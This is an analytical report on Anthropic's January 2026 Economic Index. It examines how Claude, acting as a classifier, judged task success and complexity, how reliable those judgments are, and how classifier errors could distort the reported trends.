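# How often Claude succeeds at tasks of different complexity: the January 2026 Anthropic Economic Index

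## What did the January 2026 report measure, and on what data?

On 15 January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published estimates of how often its model, Claude, succeeds at the tasks people give it. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) estimated that Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, and 49% of requests sent by software through the API, Anthropic's interface for programmers. Claude did worse on more complex tasks. Through the API, its success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The rate fell far more slowly in chat.

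For these figures, Claude itself read the transcripts, which the researchers did not, and judged whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it.

### What the earlier reports counted

The Economic Index, which Anthropic began in February 2025, is a series of reports and public datasets that track what people use Claude for across the economy. In the fifth report, from March 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the aim as understanding AI's economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare.

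The series counts tasks rather than jobs. Economists who study automation often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, only some of which a machine can take over. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists nearly 20,000 tasks across all occupations, and the Index classifies Claude's use by these tasks.

For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched one million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 to O\*NET tasks. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of use. Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters of the tasks in about 4%. Anthropic (2025) repeated the analysis in March, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added a catalogue of 630 kinds of request. Claude compiled the catalogue from the conversations to catch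 uses that O\*NET misses.

The third report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025), broke down Claude.ai use by country and US state and covered API traffic for the first time. Israel used Claude.ai at seven times the rate that its working-age population alone would predict, and Nigeria at a fifth of the predicted rate. Businesses using the API mostly handed over whole tasks, with 77% of API records showing this kind of automation, compared with about half of Claude.ai conversations.

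None of this shows how well Claude did the tasks. In the first report, an O\*NET task counted as having AI use once it appeared in 15 conversations from five different accounts, whether or not Claude succeeded. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe whether users pasted Claude's code into their own programs, checked its facts elsewhere or took its text only as inspiration. Their method also didn't account for difficulty, so instructions for a basic omelette could count as a cook's work.

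O\*NET's wording also doesn't show how hard a task is. Appel and colleagues point out in the January 2026 report that "debugging" can mean fixing a small error in one function or overhauling an entire codebase. An employer deciding whether Claude can take over debugging needs to know which of these it can do, and how often it succeeds.

### The five primitives

Appel and colleagues introduced five economic primitives, which are simple measures of a conversation obtained by asking Claude set questions about the transcript. They call Claude a classifier when they prompt it to read a transcript and choose an answer. Nine new classifiers make up the five primitives.

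Task complexity covers how long a competent professional would need without AI (the human-only time), how long a person needs with AI, and whether the conversation contains more than one task. Human and AI skills covers whether the user could have done the task alone, and the years of schooling needed to understand the user's prompt and Claude's reply. Use case is work, coursework or personal. AI autonomy is a rating from 1 to 5 of how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. Task success is the classifier's assessment of whether Claude completed the task.

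Autonomy is different from automation, which the earlier reports tracked. When a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, the task counts as automation because the user delegates all of it, but Claude's autonomy is low because it has few decisions to make.

The classifiers estimated that the work in a Claude.ai conversation would take a person an average of 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with Claude's help. They also estimated that understanding the average prompt required 12.2 years of schooling, roughly a complete high-school education. Appel and colleagues claim only "directional accuracy" for these estimates, so a group of tasks that scores higher on schooling than another is probably more demanding, but the 12.2 figure is approximate.

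The January 2026 report was the first in which Anthropic published a success rate for Claude. Microsoft researchers had published a similar measure for the company's Copilot assistant in 2025. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic applied the same primitives to a new sample from February.

### Two samples from one week

The data for the January report come from 13 to 20 November 2025. Appel and colleagues took a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai users on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and one million records from API traffic. They call the first consumer data and the second enterprise data, because each mostly represents that kind of use. These labels are approximate, since the classifier marked 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work, compared with 74% of the API records. Much of the Claude.ai use it marked as work was programming.

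The January chat sample probably misses some workplace use. Its list of plans does not include Team and Enterprise, which Anthropic sells to businesses, and Handa and colleagues also left those plans out of the first report. People who use Claude through an employer's subscription would then appear in neither the chat sample nor the API sample, unless their employer's software also calls the API.

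Most of the conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's (2026) accompanying summary. Appel and colleagues also used it as their classifier. Anthropic released a substantially stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, just after the sampling week, so the November figures do not cover it.

Data from a single week also reflect the time of year. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in mid-November to 12% in early February, which Anthropic attributes partly to students in some countries being on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same period. An overall success rate averages across everything people used Claude for that week, so it can change with the mix of uses even if Claude gets no better or worse at any of them.

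A record means something different in each of the two samples, which affects nearly every comparison between them. On Claude.ai, a record is a whole conversation, often with many turns. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, reports that it gives an error, and gets a working one on the third attempt, the whole exchange is one record, and the classifier assesses it only once.

An API record is a single prompt and its response. Requests reach Anthropic with nothing linking them to earlier exchanges, so the researchers cannot reconstruct sessions, and some records come from the middle of one. If a program makes twenty requests while fixing a bug, the sample may contain only the eleventh. The API's 49% success rate therefore applies to single exchanges, some of which are steps in a larger job, and does not translate directly into a rate for finished jobs.

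Neither sample counts each person only once, so someone who opened thirty conversations that week could appear thirty times. In an earlier check, Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations and found almost the same spread across occupations. This suggests that heavy users don't much distort the mix of tasks, but they could still raise the success rate, since they may be better at getting what they want.

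### How a conversation gets a task

When Handa and colleagues designed the matching, the full O\*NET task list did not fit in Claude's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They therefore arranged the tasks as a tree instead of having Claude choose from the list directly.

They began by converting the wording of each task into 768 numbers, in such a way that tasks with similar meanings get similar numbers, and grouped neighbouring tasks into batches of about 40. Claude proposed broader headings for each batch, merged the duplicates across batches and then assigned every task to the heading that suited it best. The finished tree has 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the bottom. (Anthropic gave the number of tasks as 17,000 in its second report.)

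Claude matches each conversation to a task by choosing the best top-level heading, then the best heading beneath it, then a task. For a conversation about a crashing script, it might choose information technology, then programming, then modifying software to correct errors. That task was the most common in November 2025, accounting for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records. Claude assigns each conversation only one task, even when several would fit. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three and got similar results.

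They then checked 150 matches by hand. The match was acceptable for 95% of conversations at the top level, 91% at the middle level and 86% at the level of the O\*NET task. With so few examples, the last figure could easily be off by five points either way, and the conversations were all ones on which users had sent feedback, so they may not be typical. Anthropic has since moved to newer models for classification, which may do better. Still, if about one conversation in seven is matched to a task it does not fit, each task's success rate includes some results that belong to other tasks, and real differences between tasks will tend to look smaller than they are.

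A conversation can match an occupation's task even if the user doesn't have that job. A question about nutrition counts as a dietitian's task whether it comes from a dietitian or someone planning dinner. For the first report, Anthropic screened out conversations unrelated to any occupation, but it dropped that screen for the second and kept everything its safety classifiers had not flagged. The January success rates likewise cover homework and household questions as well as paid work.

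### What the researchers could see

The matching and the primitives both rely on Clio, a system that Anthropic researchers described in 2024 for studying conversations in bulk without reading them. Claude goes through each conversation and answers set questions about which task it involved, how long the task takes, and whether it succeeded. Clio then adds up the answers, and the researchers work with the totals. They might learn how many conversations about fixing software errors Claude judged successful, but not what any of those users wrote.

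Small totals can also identify people, so Clio withholds the figures for any group with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. A group might be a country, a task, or one task within one country. For groups that Claude builds from the requests themselves, the minimum is 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

Appel and colleagues set stricter minimums of their own where a small sample would make an average unreliable. They compare success with complexity only across O\*NET tasks that have at least 100 conversations. Their country charts include only countries with at least 200 conversations, and their state charts include only US states with at least 100.

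The Claude.ai sample leaves out conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible violations of its safety rules, so the success rate does not cover them. The geographic analysis also leaves out conversations that came through VPNs or hosting services, which disguise a user's location. It excludes the Seychelles and Wyoming entirely because much of the traffic from both during the sampling week was abusive.

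The remaining data cover a fairly narrow range of work in detail. Just over 3,000 O\*NET tasks appeared in the Claude.ai sample, about one in six of those on the list, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. On the API, the top ten made up 32%. The November data contain no success rate for most tasks on the list, including nearly all manual tasks.

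## How did the study decide whether Claude had succeeded, and how reliable is that verdict?

Every success rate in the January 2026 report is based on a single question, whether the task succeeded, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered for each transcript. The 67% success rate for chat is the share of conversations for which it answered yes.

The gap between the measured success rate and the true one depends on how often the classifier passes failed work and fails successful work. Appel and colleagues compared the classifier with a human reader before they used it, but they don't report how often the two agreed on success. Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort the comparison between easy and hard tasks if it makes mistakes more often on hard ones.

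### From transcript to data point

Clio counts Sonnet 4.5's answer for each transcript as one data point in the totals for that transcript's O\*NET task, type of request and, for chat, country.

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies the public data, defines the success variable only as whether Claude completed the task successfully. Anthropic calls it a binary measure in the March 2026 report. The full wording of the questions is in an online appendix.

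The classifier can only answer yes or no, so it can't record partial success. If Claude writes a sound market analysis with one wrong figure, the classifier has to label the whole thing a success or a failure. It also gives a single verdict on conversations that contain several tasks, which made up 9% of the chat sample, even if Claude translates a letter well but writes a useless spreadsheet formula. Other conversations, such as twenty minutes of questions about how mortgages work, have no clear point at which a task is complete.

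The verdict also doesn't record how many attempts Claude needed. Appel and colleagues want the success measure to help show whether AI can do a task at all and how many attempts that would take, since each attempt adds to the cost of automating it. But a chat counts as one success whether Claude succeeds on the first reply or the tenth.

The privacy rules can distort success rates recomputed from the public files. Clio withholds small groups, and within each O\*NET task Anthropic labels them "not_classified", together with conversations that Claude could not classify. If 88 of a task's 100 conversations succeeded and 12 failed, the failures would fall below the minimum of 15, so the file would probably show 88 successes and 12 unclassified conversations. A researcher who dropped the unclassified ones would get a success rate of 100% instead of 88%.

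Sampling error is hardly a concern for the overall success rate. The chat averages cover 999,875 conversations, and another random sample of that size from the same week would give the same rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. For a single O\*NET task with 100 conversations, the margin is around plus or minus nine points. Neither margin includes mistakes by the classifier, Sonnet 4.5, such as passing too much bad work, and a larger sample would not reduce them.

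### How the researchers chose the question

Appel and colleagues designed several possible measures and tested them against human ratings. For chat, a researcher rated a small set of transcripts that Anthropic had permission to read because users had submitted feedback on them. For the API, the team used internal data and synthetic examples. They revised some questions and dropped the ones that performed badly.

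A simple question about success matched the human ratings better than a detailed one. Appel and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. Perhaps a long list of criteria gives the model more to misapply. The human rater may also have judged by overall impression, in which case a question asking for one would agree with the rater more often, whether or not it was more accurate.

The team also tested whether the classifier did better when it wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). They kept this for the two time estimates and for autonomy, where it substantially improved performance. They did not use it for success, so Sonnet 4.5 gives that verdict without writing out any reasoning. That is probably fine for a holiday itinerary, but a careful checker would trace the logic of a 300-line program or redo the sums in a tax calculation. If most of the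 test transcripts were easy to judge, the test would not have shown how much written reasoning helps on hard ones.

The conversations with user feedback may well have been easy to judge. People tend to send feedback when an answer has pleased or annoyed them, and some of them will have said so in the conversation too, whereas many users take the answer and leave. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that neither test set fully represents real traffic. They don't give the number of transcripts, and they mention only one human researcher, so readers can't tell how often two careful reviewers would have disagreed.

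Anthropic has since found that the choice of test transcripts can matter. In spring 2026 it let three outside research groups use Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio, to ask their own questions about Claude usage data. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, where they could check Claude's answers by reading the transcripts. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic reported that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

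Anthropic also found that the results depend on how a question is worded, so its teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. The success question has probably been revised more than the outside groups could revise theirs. But Anthropic, like those groups, could check its question only on transcripts that differed from the ones it wanted to measure.

Appel and colleagues are "very confident" in the directional accuracy of the nine classifiers. For success, that would mean that Claude actually does better on one group of tasks than another when its measured success rate is higher. They support the claim with outside evidence for the time and schooling estimates, but not for success.

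A single agreement figure would not have shown how reliable the classifier is, either. If two thirds of tasks truly succeed, a classifier that labels every task a success will agree with a perfect rater two thirds of the time. To correct the published rates, a reader would need two numbers that the report doesn't give: the share of real successes that the classifier labels as successes, and the share of real failures that it labels as successes.

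### What the classifier can see

Chat transcripts often contain evidence of whether Claude succeeded. Users paste error messages, repeat a request that Claude misunderstood, or write that a fix worked. An API record usually has less of this evidence because it stops at Claude's reply.

Even a long chat usually ends before anyone uses the work. A user might ask for a script that sorts invoices by date, copy it and close the window. If the script reads 3 April as 4 March, the user will find out later, and the transcript will look the same as if the script had worked. Silence at the end of a conversation is just as ambiguous, because people stop typing both when they are satisfied and when they give up.

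Bad advice can be even harder to detect, because it may read like good advice. The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, one of the three groups in the 2026 pilot, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. The lab counted a task as consequential if it affects other people or is hard to undo. According to Anthropic, people were most likely to delegate such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. They may not learn for months whether a letter persuaded a landlord or a deduction survived a tax audit.

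The SALT Lab also found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. A mediocre draft can become a good letter after the user edits it, but the classifier's verdict is based only on the conversation. Users also varied in how much they understood of what Claude produced, so their thanks are weaker evidence that it succeeded. For example, someone who can't read code can confirm that a program runs but not that it is secure.

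Complaints are unreliable evidence too. In its pilot, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford found that friction between users and Claude was common and often productive, because seeing Claude misunderstand a request led people to clarify what they wanted. A classifier that treated complaints as a sign of failure would mark down some conversations that ended well. The lab also found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and seemed satisfied when it helped. If Claude correctly tells someone that a business plan will lose money, the user may leave annoyed even though the answer was good. Appel and colleagues do not report how closely the success verdicts correlate with the user's mood.

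Some failures are also easier to detect from the conversation than others. Broken code tends to produce an error message that the user can paste back into the chat, but a misleading explanation of inflation does not. Much of what people ask Claude for would produce no error message if it were wrong. The June 2026 edition of the Index sorted conversations by what Claude produced, covering both chat and Cowork, a product that people use for longer tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Explanations made up 17% and guidance 11%, while code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

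In the November sample, conversations about developing software had a success rate of 61%, and their prompts took an estimated 13.8 years of schooling to understand. Conversations about managing everyday life had a success rate of 78%, and their prompts took an estimated 9.1 years. Appel and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude succeeds less often on harder tasks, but some of the difference may arise because failures are easier to see in code.

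Anthropic says that it previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. In April 2026 it launched a survey of users, then used its privacy-preserving system to link the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. The findings it has reported concern people's jobs and what they expect of AI. Anthropic could use the same method to test the success classifier by asking people whether the answers they got from Claude had held up and comparing their replies with Claude's verdicts.

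### Claude marking its own work

Most of the conversations ran on Sonnet 4.5, which was also the classifier, so the model was largely grading its own answers. It can still catch failures that are visible in the transcript, such as skipped instructions, contradictions or an unfinished task. In a chat, the classifier also has the user's later messages, which Claude did not have when it first replied.

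When Claude is the classifier, it is less likely to catch errors that come from wrong information it learned in training. Suppose Claude gives a user the wrong tax threshold because it learned the wrong figure. The same model has the same wrong figure when it classifies the exchange, so the answer looks correct. A tax adviser would notice the error, and another company's model might.

Hard tasks probably produce more failures of this kind, because a subtle flaw in a statistical argument, for example, is hard to spot for much the same reasons that it is hard to avoid. This is the main reason to suspect that the classifier counts a larger share of failures as successes as tasks get harder. If it does, Claude's true success rate falls more steeply with complexity than the measured rate.

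The classifier might also overrate writing that resembles its own, missing flaws it would notice in another model's work. Appel and colleagues report no test for this. A test could have Sonnet 4.5 and models from other companies judge the same transcripts, some with answers from Claude and some with answers from other models, to see whether Sonnet 4.5 rates Claude's answers unusually highly.

Appel and colleagues note that different models can give different classifications. They switched from Sonnet 4 in the September 2025 report to Sonnet 4.5 in January, and had previously found that such changes had modest effects. But that finding predates the success measure, and two Claude models may make many of the same errors.

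The classifier could also underestimate success on hard tasks. Users may finish a long piece of work themselves, leaving no completed result in the transcript. The classifier might also mark a correct answer as a failure if the answer is too difficult for it to assess. These errors would make the decline in success look steeper than it is.

### How mistakes change the trend

Some simple algebra shows how large these effects could be. Call the true share of successful tasks *p*. The classifier passes a share *s* of the real successes and a share *f* of the real failures. The measured success rate is the sum of the two:

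measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

Suppose the classifier passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so that *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. These values are made up, since nobody has published the real ones. If the true success rate is 70% on easy tasks, the measured rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 72%. If the true rate is 50% on hard tasks, the measured rate is 60%. A fall of 20 points appears as a fall of 12, because the classifier's mistakes shrink every difference to (*s* − *f*), or 60%, of its true size.

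That calculation assumes the classifier is equally good on easy and hard tasks. The table keeps the easy tasks as they are and varies what happens on the hard ones.

| Classifier on hard tasks | True success, easy to hard | Measured success, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes as on easy tasks | 70% to 50% | 72% to 60% |
| Passes 50% of failures instead of 30% | 70% to 50% | 72% to 70% |
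| Passes 70% of successes instead of 90% | 70% to 50% | 72% to 50% |
| Passes 70% of successes instead of 90% | 70% to 70% | 72% to 58% |

If the classifier judges hard tasks more leniently than easy ones, it can hide almost all of a large decline in success, while judging them more strictly can make success appear to decline when it doesn't.

The formula can be rearranged to estimate the true rate from the measured one, giving *p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, the 67% measured in chat implies a true rate of 62%, and the 49% measured on the API implies 32%. With a stricter classifier, where *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, the true rates would be 81% and 56%. Both sets of values are plausible, so the headline rates could be well over ten points too high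 or too low.

The trend in API success rates is more robust than the rates themselves. As long as the classifier passes real successes more often than real failures, the measured success rate can't be lower than *f*, the share of failures it passes. The measured rate is roughly 45% on the longest API tasks, so the classifier passes at most about 45% of failures there, which rules out the 50% in the table's second row.

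Claude probably does succeed less often on the longer API tasks, though how much less is uncertain. The classifier's error rates would have to change a lot between short and long tasks to explain the whole decline in measured success, from around 60% to roughly 45%. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3 on the short tasks, which makes true success there 50%. If true success were also 50% on the long tasks and *f* stayed at 0.3, *s* would have to fall to 0.6 to produce the measured 45%. The classifier would then be rejecting four in ten good answers to long tasks, compared with one in ten for short tasks.

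In chat the decline is smaller, and classifier errors can distort it more easily. Measured success is 70% for tasks that need less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level ones. If the classifier passes 90% of true successes and 30% of failures at both levels, true success falls from 67% to 60%. But if it passes 40% of failures on the college-level tasks, true success there is only 52%. That ten-point difference in leniency would turn a fairly flat trend into a steep one, and a small validation set could easily miss it.

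The same arithmetic can be used to check whether classifier errors alone could explain the gap between software and everyday tasks. Suppose Claude actually succeeded at 65% of the tasks in each group, and the classifier passed 90% of those successes. To produce the measured rates of 61% for software and 78% for everyday tasks, the classifier would also have to pass about 7% of the software failures and 56% of the everyday ones. Error messages might make software failures easier to catch, but probably not by that much. So Claude is probably worse at the software tasks, though the 17-point gap may exaggerate the difference.

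### Can noisy measures still reveal a pattern?

Appel and colleagues accept that the measures are noisy but argue that several simple ones can together provide important signals. They add that the measures relate to each other in intuitive and consistent ways, which suggests that they capture something real about how people use Claude.

The algebra supports part of this. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in every group, differences between groups shrink but keep their direction, and a million records are enough to detect even small differences. Combining several measures helps less here than it would with separate sources, because the same model produces all of them from the same transcripts. Heavy technical detail in a conversation might lead Claude both to estimate that the task takes many hours and to doubt that the task succeeded. Long tasks would then show lower success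 rates even if Claude was no worse at them.

Intuitive results are also weak evidence that the classifier is accurate when the opposite results would have been intuitive too. Appel and colleagues found that success was lower in countries where prompts required more schooling but higher in US states where they did, although the relationship across states was no longer significant once they controlled for other factors. They suggest that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks, and that education may not improve success where conditions are more alike. Both explanations are reasonable, but the opposite results would have been easy to explain as well.

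The March 2026 report contains a better test. Anthropic applied the success measure to February conversations and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. They might have brought easier tasks, so the researchers compared users within the same O\*NET task and type of request, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the Claude model, the type of use and the country, the difference was about 4 points.

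People should get better at using Claude with practice, and the measure shows more experienced users succeeding more often, even after controlling for several other factors. That counts in the measure's favour, but Anthropic raises other explanations for the difference, including that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

The classifier's mistakes could also explain why experienced users score higher. These users may state their goals more clearly and say when Claude has met them, which would make their successes easier to recognise. If true success is 70% for everyone, but the classifier recognises 95% of experienced users' successes and 90% of newer users', experienced users will score 3.5 points higher. No one can interpret differences this small with confidence until the classifier's error rates have been measured.

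According to Appel and colleagues, the strongest validation would be evidence that the measures capture real variation in labour-market outcomes. They note that outside economists have already used the Index's older distinction between automation and augmentation to study changes in the labour market. That is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't test the success classifier, which measures something different and has its own errors.

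Checking a few hundred more transcripts by hand would be a more direct test. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks as successes 50% of failures on hard tasks and 30% on easy ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need around 90 failures from each group. If Claude truly succeeds at 70% of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, that means rating about 300 easy transcripts and 180 hard ones. The raters would need to know the subjects well, and for programming tasks they would have to run the code.

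## How did the study measure how complex a task was?

Appel and colleagues measured complexity mainly with two separate estimates made by Claude: the hours a professional would need to do the task without AI, and the years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompt. They call schooling their "core measure" of complexity when they compare speedup and success across tasks, and they use hours for a separate comparison with success.

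The two measures can rank tasks differently. Copying 2,000 addresses from scanned forms into a spreadsheet might take a clerk two days, but a child could understand the request. A specialist lawyer might take ten minutes to answer whether an indemnity survives the novation of a contract, but few people without legal training would understand the question. The data entry is far more complex than the legal question by human-only time, but far less complex by schooling. If Claude handled one well and the other badly, success would appear to rise with complexity on one measure and fall on the other.

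Claude also answered two yes-or-no questions related to complexity. The table gives all four measures for the whole chat sample and for the two kinds of request that Appel and colleagues used as examples.

| Claude's estimate | All chat | Developing software | Managing everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only time | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
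| More than one task | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| User could have done it alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |

Software requests are well above average on the schooling measure but barely above average on the time measure. The share of conversations with several tasks hardly varies. Whether the user could have done the work alone depends on the user as well as the task, since a florist may be unable to write a simple database query that a programmer would find easy.

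The measures also gave conflicting signs of how complexity changed over time. Anthropic (2026) found that in its February 2026 sample, average schooling had fallen from 12.2 to 11.9 years and the time people would need without AI had fallen by about two minutes, which suggests that chat tasks had become slightly simpler. But Claude also judged that people were slightly less able to do the tasks without AI, which suggests that the tasks had become more complex.

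### Estimating the hours

For both time estimates, Appel and colleagues lightly modified prompts from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). For the first estimate, Claude reads the transcript and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks Claude did in it. Claude is told to assume that this person has the right skills and tools and already knows the background, so the estimate leaves out the time it takes to learn a subject or an unfamiliar codebase.

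The estimate covers everything in the transcript, so a conversation with five twenty-minute translations counts as 100 minutes, though it is no harder than a single translation. Human-only time averages 1.7 hours on the API and 3.1 hours in chat, perhaps partly because an API record contains only one exchange.

Claude writes two to five sentences of reasoning before it estimates how long a task would take. This step improved the estimates, perhaps because the time a task takes is usually the sum of the times for its parts. For a market report, Claude can allow three hours for finding the figures, two for writing and one for charts, instead of guessing the total. Claude estimates schooling without writing out its reasoning first.

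### Estimating the schooling

On the schooling scale, 12 years corresponds to a high-school education and 16 to a college degree. Anthropic's June 2026 report described the measure as a reading level. Its main weakness is that how hard a request is to read can differ from how hard the task is to do. A ten-year-old could understand a request to build a multiplayer chess website, but few adults could build one. A request to change a pasted chemistry paper to British spelling may get a very high score, even though the task is easy.

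Anthropic's documentation for the public data describes the variable as the years of education "required for the task", but the variable does not measure the education needed to do the work.

In the June data, Claude's replies scored about a year higher than the prompts on average. The gap was widest when users described something for Claude to build: 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games, and 1.7 for apps and websites. Anthropic attributes some of the gap to terse, informal prompts. The gap was close to zero for blogs and academic papers, possibly because users paste in drafts written in the style they want back.

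In the November chat sample, prompts and replies both averaged 12.2 years of schooling, so brief prompts may have mattered less. Still, Appel and colleagues warn that the measure may somewhat underestimate the schooling that many tasks need. If hard tasks get low scores because users describe them briefly, some of Claude's failures on hard tasks will be counted as failures on easy ones. Success would then appear to fall less steeply with schooling than it really does.

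Appel and colleagues checked the measure against the education of actual workers. They averaged the schooling scores for each occupation's tasks and compared the result with the share of its workers who have at least a bachelor's degree. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these shares for workers aged 25 and over, using survey data from 2022 and 2023. Occupations with a larger share of graduates tended to have higher schooling scores.

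So the measure can probably separate legal work from kitchen work. The comparison is weaker evidence about individual occupations, because Appel and colleagues sorted the data into 20 equal groups and plotted only each group's average. It also can't show whether the measure separates hard legal questions from easy ones, which matters more for judging whether Claude does worse as the same kind of work gets harder.

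### Speedup

Speedup is the time a person needs to do a task alone divided by the time they need with AI. If a task takes an hour alone and ten minutes with Claude, the speedup is 6. In chat, Appel and colleagues found an average speedup of 9 for tasks with prompts at high-school level and 12 for those at college level. API speedups were higher at every level of schooling.

Claude estimates how many minutes each user spent, since no one timed them. It bases the estimate on the number and complexity of the user's messages, and on how long it would take to read the replies, think and type. It can also add time for running code or acting on advice outside the conversation, if that was directly part of the task. Small errors in this estimate can change the speedup a lot. If the user in the example above spent 15 minutes with Claude instead of ten, the speedup falls from sixfold to fourfold. Overestimating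 how long a task would take a person without AI also inflates the speedup, so tasks estimated to be long will tend to show large speedups even when the extra length is only Claude's mistake.

The ratio also compares how long a competent professional would need without AI with how long the user took with Claude, whatever the user's skill. A beginner who gets a working spreadsheet in 15 minutes might otherwise have spent a whole weekend on it, but the speedup is calculated from the hour an accountant would have needed.

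An API request may have no user whose time could be measured, as when a company's software sends Claude thousands of invoices overnight. Yet the average API record has an estimated five minutes of human time with AI. It is unclear what such estimates mean for fully automated requests, and the larger API speedups depend on them.

The estimates are probably too high in general. In the November 2025 study, Claude estimated that AI cut the time for a task by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings. The largest it cites is 56%, or a little over twofold, and in some uses AI made people slower. Anthropic suggests the gap may arise because people spend more time refining Claude's work after the conversation ends, or because the trials tested older models.

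### Checking the hours against recorded times

Anthropic tested the time estimates in two ways for the November 2025 study. The first test was whether the wording of the prompt affected them. Researchers took 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share and had Claude estimate the times using several versions of the prompt. One version referred to an "employee with appropriate skills", for example, and another to a "skilled professional". The logarithms of the estimated times had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. The wording therefore had little effect on the estimates, though they could still be consistently wrong.

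The second test used records of real work from open-source software projects. These projects often track each job with a ticket in a program called JIRA, and some tickets include both the developers' initial time estimate and the time the job took. Anthropic gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 such jobs and compared its time estimates with the recorded times.

| Who estimated | Correlation of rankings (Spearman) | Correlation of log times (Pearson) |
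|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The first column of figures shows how well the estimates rank jobs from shortest to longest, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The second also accounts for how far apart the times are. It uses logarithms, so mistaking one hour for two counts as much as mistaking ten for twenty.

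Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates were only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for the rankings, especially as the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. The gap is larger on the second measure. Squaring the correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log times, and Claude's for about 21%. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Sonnet 4, so newer models may do better still.

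Claude also tended to overestimate the length of short jobs and underestimate that of long ones, and overestimates were more common overall. Anthropic infers that real tasks may vary more in length than its estimates do, and may be slightly shorter on average.

If the same compression affects the Economic Index, Claude's success rate will seem to fall faster with each hour of task length than it really does. Suppose Claude succeeds at 60% of half-hour tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks, but estimates their lengths as one hour and five hours. The 15-point fall then seems to happen over four hours instead of seven and a half. Random errors make the fall look slower, because they mix short tasks with long ones. Averaging over many conversations removes much of the random error but not the compression.

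When Claude estimates time for the Economic Index, it reads the whole conversation and reasons before answering. In the JIRA test, it saw only a short description of each job and had to answer with a number alone. The extra information and reasoning ought to improve the estimates, but the JIRA correlations don't measure by how much. They also don't cover tasks such as lesson plans, contracts or travel itineraries. Anthropic says it lacks real-world data to validate the estimates Claude makes from conversations.

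### One model rating both complexity and success

Claude estimates a task's length and judges its success from the same transcript, so a single misreading can affect both. For example, a set of tasks might each take a professional two hours, and Claude might succeed at 60% of them. Half the transcripts are full of jargon, and Claude estimates those tasks at three hours and marks 55% as successes. It estimates the rest at one hour and marks 65% as successes. Success would then appear to fall by ten percentage points between one-hour and three-hour tasks, even though every task was the same length and Claude was equally good at all of them.

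In chat, a failure can make a task look longer. If a user has to ask five times for a working formula, the transcript grows, and Claude may overestimate the size of the task. Failures would then be overrepresented among the tasks rated as long, which would exaggerate the decline in success on longer tasks.

The wording of the time prompt could have the opposite effect. In the original version, Claude estimates the time for the work it did, which may be less than the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a 40-page grant application and Claude stops after two pages. Claude may estimate the time needed to write two pages, so a failure at a long task would count as a failure at a short one. This would lower the success rate for short tasks, raise it for long ones, and hide some of the real decline in success as tasks get longer.

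The schooling measure is less affected by these last two problems, because a bad reply does not change the wording of the original request, though jargon can still affect it. A decline on both measures is therefore somewhat more convincing than a decline on one, but the second decline is not independent confirmation of the first.

Anthropic could test whether Claude's errors in estimating hours are linked to its errors in judging success. Claude would estimate the hours from the user's first message alone, and a different company's model would judge success. If long tasks still succeeded less often, linked errors would be an unlikely explanation.

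### What an average hides

Appel and colleagues compare complexity with success across whole O\*NET tasks. Their success rate for tasks of five hours or more covers O\*NET tasks that average at least five hours. Many of the conversations within them may have been much shorter.

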